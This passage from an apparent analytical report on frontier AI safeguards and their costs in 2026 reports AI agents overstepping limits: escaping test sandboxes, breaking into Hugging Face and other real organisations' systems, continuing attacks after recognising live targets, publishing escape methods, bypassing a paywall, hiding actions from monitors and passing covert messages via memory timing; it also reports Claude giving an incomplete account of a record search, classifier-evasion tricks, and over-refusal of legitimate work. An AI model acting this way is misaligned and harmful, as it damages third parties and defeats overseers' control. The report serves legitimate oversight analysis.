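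In effect, Anthropic kept an if-then commitment by delaying wide release. It had the capability but no safeguards that it trusted for general use, and it said it needed to develop them before offering models of this class widely. The company was prudent to restrict access, but it had to because its classifiers were not ready.

Restricting access also protects less as more people are given it. According to a post on a personal blog, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), Anthropic said on 2 June that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each new organisation can repair its own systems, but an attacker could also take over its accounts. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without similar safeguards, so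 it had reason to accept some of that risk.

OpenAI had safeguards for Astra's release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. But the safeguards were still crude. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that they might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a customer's task.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven weeks before the company first rated a model Critical, the rating that requires stronger protection during development. Those agents may or may not have deserved that rating themselves.

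AISI's testers usually switch safeguards off, as they did for Zero Energy, so their results reveal little about whether the safeguards were ready. The tests do show how much depends on the safeguards. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes simulations in which Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, attacked targets outside its instructions. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tests a model this way has to rely on the test environment to contain it.

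### Isolation of agents

Developers had seen signs that the barriers meant to contain models during testing might fail. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI described a model that completed a broken security exercise by reaching the system that hosted the test. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview had escaped from a secured computer after a tester told it to try. The model then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

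The intrusion at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR examined the agents' records and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's barriers failed to separate the agents or contain them, and its monitoring did not stop the attack.

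METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored them. Earlier accounts had suggested that they wanted to cheat. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the model as hacking Hugging Face to get the solutions to its test. In either case, the agents used a third party's systems to try to do well on a test.

The news led Anthropic to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six of them, four of which affected the same organisation, according to the passage Willison quotes.

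Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the test environment connected to the internet. As a result, models that had been told to attack practice targets found real ones.

CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live but kept attacking them. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but reasoned that it wasn't, partly because the system date was 2026. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

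Opus 4.7 took passwords and data from a company's live systems, and harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on fifteen real computers, according to Bénin Web TV's *Claude : Anthropic révèle un quatrième incident de cybersécurité impliquant Opus 4.6* (2026). CyberScoop says that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions, while The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says that none had. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

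On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed in July. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) explains that Anthropic felt pressure to publish quickly and relied on Claude to search for the relevant records. Staff discovered the gap while gathering records for METR, then widened the review to about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. Anthropic admitted that it had trusted Claude's account of the search too readily, the same problem of checking AI with AI that AISI's leaders raised in November.

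The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, dated 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), most likely describes the same four incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report, says that the filing detailed "previously undisclosed" failures in which four models had reached real computer systems. However, the July post had covered three models and the September post added one, and in all the accounts the cause was an internet connection that should have been off during tests with an outside partner.

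The prospectus appears to have added details. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one of them, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, gained administrator access to someone else's system and reached an individual's personal data. The total should therefore be four incidents, the oldest of which went unnoticed for about seven months.

To fill gaps in its safeguards, Anthropic strengthened the isolation of its tests, added automatic monitoring for unexpected internet access and gave its testing partners new security rules, according to Bénin Web TV. These measures required neither a scientific advance nor an accurate forecast of what Mythos 5 could do. Any team running an attack exercise on a supposedly closed network can check that the network is closed. Collingridge's objection that nobody can design controls for a danger they can't yet foresee therefore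 does not excuse the delay here.

The usual practice of adding safeguards after the capability test is also flawed. It works against misuse by customers, which happens after the test, but not against an agent that can do harm during the test.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic defending its testing on the grounds that, before a model's release, "we don't yet know what it is capable of." That is a good reason to test, but an equally good reason to use safeguards strong enough for the most capable model the developer might plausibly have built. Developers instead ran the models they understood least with some of their normal safeguards off. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its commercial products would have added a layer of defence that these tests lacked.

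Better training has not yet solved the problem. Anthropic reported that in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning rates". The models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. In October the company also disclosed that Claude had again acted without human authorisation, bypassing a paywall to get voter counts for the US state of Georgia. The counts were public totals and the harm was slight.

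The true number of incidents may be higher than the number known. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and several other sites, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed this before Reuters did. Anthropic has given METR broad access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, which should make its count easier to trust. Both companies paused some training after the summer's incidents.

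### Weight security

Weight security was one of the earliest promises. Anthropic described two-person approval for access to its model weights in July 2023 and reported in May 2025 that the system was working. The 22 months between these statements are one of the few public indications of how long such a safeguard takes to put in place, though parts of it may have been working sooner.

The ASL-3 security standard added more than 100 new controls. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security, and reported 5.2% in security and related roles. The standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the model weights. It left out sophisticated insiders, government programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources, so the weights could still be exposed to the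 attackers most able to steal them even if every control worked perfectly.

Anthropic justified leaving out these attackers by saying that further tests should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This was plausible in 2025, because a government that wants a biological weapon can hire biologists. It became much harder to defend in June 2026, when Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if they used it without safeguards, as anyone who stole the weights could.

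One of the May 2025 controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, was unfinished by Anthropic's own account. The weights are very large, so a low limit makes them slow to copy. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and no more than one megabyte a second can leave, a thief needs almost twelve days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. At a hundred megabytes a second, the thief needs less than three hours. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and said it expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

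Outsiders could verify little of this. Anthropic holds security certificates, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which show that independent auditors examined its general security practices, but not that its controls would stop a capable thief from taking the weights. The company said that outside experts had reviewed its initial design and suggested important improvements, but its report did not include their findings. An auditor could publish an overall verdict on whether the controls meet the standard without giving a detailed list of weaknesses that would help attackers.

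The next public evidence came with the October 2026 prospectus. According to NDTV, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. In doing so, it followed METR's advice to secure what it had before building something stronger. But the delay also showed that, 17 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, its security was not ready for the model it was about to train.

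There are two likely explanations. The threat may have grown, since a more capable model is worth more to a thief and AI has made attackers more capable. Or Anthropic may have been finishing work it should have done earlier, such as the limits on outgoing data. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the published accounts of the filing don't list the weaknesses the company was repairing. A lack of reported thefts doesn't help either, because copying a set of weights leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

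### The four areas compared

| Area | When work began | When the capability was reported | What was missing | Were safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | By 2024, when outsiders attacked Anthropic's early classifiers | Anthropic couldn't rule it out in May 2025, and reported significant help for well-resourced groups in June 2026 | Cover for other weapons at first; independent approval | Yes, at release, with gaps |
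| Cyber security | By December 2025, when OpenAI was planning for High models | High in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Critical in September | Safeguards fit for general use in April; enough protection during development | Partly |
| Isolation of agents | Before 2026, but without basic checks | Early signs in 2024, a clear warning in April 2026 | Proof that tests were offline; alarms that worked in time | No |
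| Weight security | By July 2023 | No single date, since weights are worth stealing from the start | Protection against governments and sophisticated insiders; published audit results | Outsiders can't tell |

Early work helped most in biology, where it gave Anthropic a year of practice with classifiers before the company reported a more serious danger. The lack of a known biological attack is weak evidence that this work helped, because such attacks were rare before AI as well. In cyber security, early work allowed both companies to release models under limits, but it came too late to protect Hugging Face.

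The difference partly reflects how the harm happens. Someone who gets dangerous advice about biology still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, so a developer has some time to notice and correct a mistake. When an agent breaks into a network, the model's own action is the harm, so a safeguard added even a day later can't prevent it.

Most of this record comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published more about their safeguards and failures than most of their competitors. Anthropic looked for its breaches only after OpenAI disclosed one, so a developer that has reported none may not have looked. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

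## What does precaution cost a company?

A frontier developer that takes precautions uses computing power, staff and time on them, and loses sales. Anthropic has measured how much computing power its classifiers use and what share of requests they refuse. Most of the rest has only been estimated, and companies have published no figures for some of it.

### What classifiers cost to run

A classifier reads every request and answer, so it makes each one more expensive to handle. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype built from the same model it protected. The prototype was hard to break but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

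The researchers then trained smaller classifiers and gave them a much longer list of harmless subjects to let through. The new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version screened only for help with chemical weapons. When the team applied the same method to its broader rules, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%.

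*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how, over the next year, Anthropic made the classifiers much cheaper to run, although its first change raised the cost by 50%. Attackers had learned to scatter a request through computer code, or to have the model answer in riddles, so that neither the question nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. The team built an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together, and it missed fewer attacks than the old system.

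The team then put a classifier that uses little compute in front of an updated exchange classifier. The first classifier checks all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10% of the total. Suspicious requests get a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can flag harmless requests quite often.

Finally, the researchers replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it generates text. The model already computes this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

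| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Requests refused per 10,000 | Serious flaws found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifiers | 100 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first | 28 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The last system was the cheapest and the hardest to break, although its flaw score is based on a single flaw found in about 198,000 attempts. It refused slightly more requests than the previous two systems.

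Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure came from a sample of conversations and covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 figure counts individual queries over a month and covers all four kinds of weapon. Compared with the old classifiers in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

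The 3.5 in the table is a share of the old classifiers' cost, not the model's. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0. A classifier of the same size would be a larger share of a cheaper model's cost.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave a higher figure in the same month. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that in some models the classifiers made up "close to 5% of total inference costs" (the cost of running the models for users) and that they cut into the company's margins. Both figures can be right, because the 1% is an estimate for the newest system on one model, and in January 2026 other models were probably still using older classifiers.

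Anthropic's spending gives a rough ceiling on the dollar cost of classifiers. Research & Development World puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply that it spent about $7.3 billion on everything else, including serving customers. If classifiers accounted for 5% of that $7.3 billion, they would cost about $360 million, or 2% of revenue. At 1%, they would cost about $70 million.

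At the January 2025 overhead, classifiers would have made up about 19% of the serving bill, or up to $1.4 billion in those six months. Anthropic avoided most of that expense because it had been running classifiers long enough to learn how to make them cheap. A developer that builds its first classifier in a hurry is likely to pay closer to the January 2025 rate.

### What false refusals cost

An average refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but the refusals aren't spread evenly across customers. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. A toxicologist may therefore be refused wrongly every week, even if most customers never are.

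Even a tiny rate of blocked queries can become a noticeable nuisance for someone running an agent all day. If a classifier stops one query in 2,000 at random, a session of 100 queries has about a 5% chance of at least one interruption. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can hand a blocked question about biology, chemistry or cyber security to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The calculation above doesn't explain that figure, because real interruptions cluster by subject.

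Passing the question to a weaker model inconveniences the customer less than refusing would, because they still get an answer, though not from the model they chose.

Customers still complained, and Axios lists a model "too keen to refuse legitimate requests" among the main criticisms that Anthropic's September update was meant to address. Besides the cut in medical and biology interruptions, Anthropic said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cyber security interruptions per session. If Anthropic could remove that many three months after launch, the original safeguards had been blocking a lot of legitimate work, or the new ones let more dangerous work through. The company has published interruption rates, but not the number of customers who left because of the interruptions.

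### Customers who don't want to be watched

Some attacks are visible only across many conversations, so a developer has to keep records to find them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would store all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. It promised not to train on this data.

Many businesses had bought AI on the condition that the developer stored none of their data. Banks and law firms handle other people's confidential information, and Forrester warned its readers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's admission that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow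 and offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

Anthropic discussed the problem again in its October prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in his newsletter thezvi, lists retention as one reason the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. He also lists customers' dislike of several Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown was due to retention.

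On 23 November Anthropic changed the policy. Business customers can now keep the records on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Metz explains how the new system works. The customer still has to keep 30 days of prompts and answers but holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic receives an alert without the underlying data.

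Anthropic worked on the new system with more than 100 customers and expects the storage fees to be "immaterial". The system therefore removes much of the commercial cost while keeping some of the protection. It should work well when a criminal has broken into an honest company's account, because the company will want to know, but it is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic can no longer read the transcript that would prove it.

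Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a way to hide customers' prompts and answers from itself even while its computers process them. If customers come to expect that, a developer that wants to look for attacks across many conversations will need a method that works without reading any of them.

### Sales that a company turns down

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it gave up sales to everyone else. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Research & Development World. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it would otherwise have sold that computing at a profit or not at all. The organisations with access paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus.

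The restriction was also fairly short. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. The company therefore lost about two months of general sales of its most capable kind of model, and recovered some of that revenue by charging a small group of customers a high price.

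The dispute with the Pentagon was less predictable. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

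Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that other customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Published accounts of the prospectus give no figure for the business lost, or for any users who chose Claude because of the company's stand. Revenue kept growing quickly after February, so the damage was not crippling, but Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute.

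This case is a poor guide to what usage limits normally cost. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually buys elsewhere, and the supplier loses one contract. Here the customer could also discourage others from buying. Amodei has said that a more ordinary refusal to sell, cutting off access in China, cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars.

### Staff and research budgets

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an audited figure for the share of its spending that goes to safety. Anthropic's $9.74 billion of research and development covers everything from training new models to studying how they might deceive people.

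Staff numbers give a rough idea of the cost of security, one part of that work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In May 2025 it reported that 5.2% of its workforce was in security and related roles. If that share has not changed, about 275 people now do this work. Even at an assumed $1 million a year each, including equipment and overheads, they would cost $275 million, less than 1% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the twelve months to September.

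The burden may be greater than salaries alone, because experienced security engineers are scarce and a developer can't always hire more. Safety research also needs computing power. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August. A company that does this gives up whatever else its researchers would have run on the same machines.

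An auditor would first have to decide what counts as safety spending, because some projects, such as securing model weights, protect both the company and the public. A developer could report a large or small safety budget from the same accounts, depending on how it classified these projects. The figure would be meaningful only if the company listed the projects it included and used the same definition every year.

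### The pauses of 2026

In its longest known delay, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by a month or more to improve the security of its model weights. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the company told investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

After its agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic also stopped some cyber security tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks. The company said in a post of 31 August that that pause was several weeks long. The published accounts of the prospectus don't cover what had to change before the work restarted.

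OpenAI announced the first of two pauses on 18 August, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber security. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI started releasing Astra six days after that run began. The pause may have delayed the launch, but by weeks at most.

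The second pause began after an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October.

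OpenAI used those 11 days to attack its own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models try to escape the environments where it trains them. The models found ways out of sandboxes and onto the live internet, and ways to pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. In one experiment, agents communicated through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, without needing a network connection or shared files, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

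The exercise also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's computers. Brotli's maintainers have since released fixed versions.

OpenAI has resumed training, but its frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The company has to keep updating those copies, and a model that learns to browse on them may be less prepared for real websites. OpenAI has not published an estimate of either effect.

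Eleven days was a short pause for so many repairs. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But OpenAI had also been satisfied when the August pause ended, and the next incident came about three weeks after its largest run began. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported finding weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

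OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Shelving it delayed sales and wasted some of the money OpenAI had spent on training, though some of the work probably carried over to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested on Zero Energy. OpenAI has not said publicly what the decision cost.

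### What a month's delay might cost

Anthropic's growth makes it possible to estimate the price of lost time. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose that a delay pushes the company's whole growth path back by *m* months. If *R* is the revenue it would have earned in a quarter and *g* is the factor by which revenue grows each quarter, the loss in that quarter is

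R × (1 − g^(−m/3)).

For Anthropic, *R* is $16.8 billion and *g* is 1.45, which means growth of about 13% a month. With a one-month delay, it would have earned about $14.8 billion in the quarter, about $2 billion less.

| Delay | Loss in the quarter if all growth waits for the new model | Loss if half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $0.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2 weeks | $0.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
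| 1 month | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 months | $5.2 billion | $2.8 billion |

The middle column is at the upper end of what a delay is likely to cost in one quarter, because it assumes that only the new model would make revenue grow. A company whose new model is late still signs up new customers for its existing models, and its current customers find new uses for them. Some customers who are waiting for the new model will also spend the money when the model arrives.

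A month's delay in one stage of training also need not delay the release by a month, because the company can make up some of the time later. While Anthropic was improving its security, it could still prepare data, test ideas on smaller models and improve the models it was already selling. It could use the computers set aside for the new model to serve customers or run other research.

The company wouldn't save much by selling less, though. It has already committed to paying for most of its computing, so when revenue falls by $2 billion, profit may fall by nearly as much.

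The loss could be larger than the table suggests. A company that stays a month behind loses revenue every quarter until it catches up, and the loss grows with the business. A delay in pre-training reduces revenue later, when the finished model would have gone on sale, and quarterly revenue may be higher by then. If customers move to a competitor during the delay and stay there, the company loses more than a month of growth. Anthropic's slower third quarter suggests that customers notice when a rival has the better model.

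Even by the lower estimates, a pause costs far more than most of the safeguards that might have prevented it. At $1 billion, a one-month pause costs more than twice the upper bound for half a year of Anthropic's classifiers, and more than three years of the security staff estimated above.

The test from the earlier example, in which starting on a safeguard early costs an extra $50 million, gives the same result from the company's point of view. If starting early would prevent a month-long pause costing $1 billion, the company can expect to save money by doing so when the chance of otherwise needing that pause is above 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work more than once in 2026.

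## When does safety work also make money?

A safeguard that spares a company a month-long pause can pay for itself. People who expect business incentives to favour safety argue more broadly that an unsafe model loses customers, attracts lawsuits, drives away good researchers and gives governments a reason to step in, so even a company that cares only about profit will invest heavily in safety. Anthropic expressed a similar view to investors in its IPO prospectus. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote the company's belief that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". But Anthropic also said in the prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

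### The company's own test

From the company's point of view, a safeguard pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × L + S > C.

Here *p₀* is the yearly chance of an incident without the safeguard, *p₁* is the chance with it, *L* is the loss the company itself would bear, *S* is the profit from any added sales, and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard.

Suppose an incident would cost the company $10 billion and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of one from 10% to 4%. On average, that saves $600 million a year. If the safeguard costs $200 million, the company comes out $400 million ahead even if no customer notices it.

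*S* can also be negative. If the same safeguard blocked so many harmless requests that the company lost $450 million in profit, the company would be $50 million worse off with it. The result also depends on whether outsiders can trace the incident back to the company. If they could do so only a quarter of the time, the expected saving would fall to $150 million, less than the safeguard costs.

Outsiders can't fill in these numbers for a real developer. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic's prospectus omitted its spending on safety research. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing, based on a single week in July. That figure shows some effort but doesn't show whether the work earned any money.

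### Models that follow instructions

The best example of safety research that made money is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an early version by a team at OpenAI. The team started with GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given and often didn't do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked GPT-3's answers.

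The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, at 175 billion. Giving the largest version this training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI made the new models the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and used a similar method to build ChatGPT later that year. In the company's test, *S* was very large and *C* was small, so the work would have been profitable even if it had prevented no incidents.

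Training the models to follow instructions made them safer in some ways, such as making up facts less often. But they also obeyed most harmful instructions, and they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers asked for it. Customers had a reason to pay for models that followed instructions. Developers had to add refusals of dangerous requests separately, and few customers buy a model because of its refusals.

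### What business buyers reward

If businesses want controllable models, as Amodei claims, safer developers should win more business customers. Market shares appear to fit this prediction. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32% of business use of AI models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded Anthropic's safety practices C+, OpenAI's C and Google's C−.

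Three companies are far too few to establish a link, and Anthropic's lead has other plausible explanations. The Tech Portal attributes much of it to coding, where Anthropic had 42% of the market, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits the company's early focus on business customers. The market shares also match figures published by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, which concluded that businesses mostly move to whichever model performs best. Customers may see a model that writes reliable code as safer, but they may not have considered the risk of biological weapons when choosing it.

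Customers' purchases give a better idea of their priorities. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers therefore move to new models before anyone has much experience of how safe they are. Open models, which people can download and modify to remove safeguards, handled 13% of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers will pay a lot more for some work. The figures don't show how much customers pay for safety and how much for ability.

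Customers have been clearer about safeguards that get in their way. Axios contrasts the commercially friendly tone of Anthropic's September launch, which promised fewer interruptions, with OpenAI's more sober warnings about Astra. Bonifacic reports that Anthropic also exempted the latest version of its Opus model from the 30-day data retention rule before softening the rule for Mythos and Fable. In both cases, Anthropic was selling safeguards that inconvenience customers less. That could reflect better engineering rather than less protection, but customers cannot easily tell which.

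Customers can reward a company for seeming safe, but few of them can check whether it is. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 level of safeguards before it reached the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had launched its first ASL-3 model without doing so. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete noted that the detailed warning tests originally promised were still missing. To notice the change, an ordinary customer would have had to compare several versions of a long policy. Buyers can't punish a change they don't see, so the company earns the same from its reputation either way.

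### Lawsuits, lost trust and staff

Anthropic's prospectus lists several ways an unsafe model could cost the company money. It could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely these losses are.

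Lawsuits have changed how one AI company treats its users. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for young users that month. A year later, facing more lawsuits, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases. The families in these cases knew which product their children had used, but people harmed in a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

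*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) looked for this pattern on a larger scale by matching 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account. The study did not measure what the incidents cost, but it recommends that future research link them to fines, lawsuits and share prices.

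Share prices can't yet show how investors reacted to the best-documented incidents, because Anthropic listed only in November 2026 and OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. Private valuations are a rough substitute. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets. The company's valuation rose from $183 billion that September to $380 billion the following February, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Any penalty was too small to see beside the company's growth, and Anthropic may have gained some credit for catching the attackers.

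After Anthropic disclosed breaches in July 2026, its estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, but Yeni Şafak links the fall to slower growth and cheaper competitors. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also didn't visibly send customers to Anthropic, its main rival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the same quarter. Both companies had admitted to break-ins by then, so customers worried about them had no obviously better choice.

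The evidence that safety attracts staff is stronger, but not conclusive. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But Anthropic was also growing fast and its shares were rising, which would attract engineers with no interest in safety.

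Losing skilled people is expensive for a frontier developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. Staff can judge a company's safety better than customers can, because they see unreleased models and internal arguments. A company that uses its commitment to safety to recruit therefore has to keep satisfying people who know a lot about its failings. Some of them leave or speak out when it doesn't.

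### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments have had the most direct effect on sales. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

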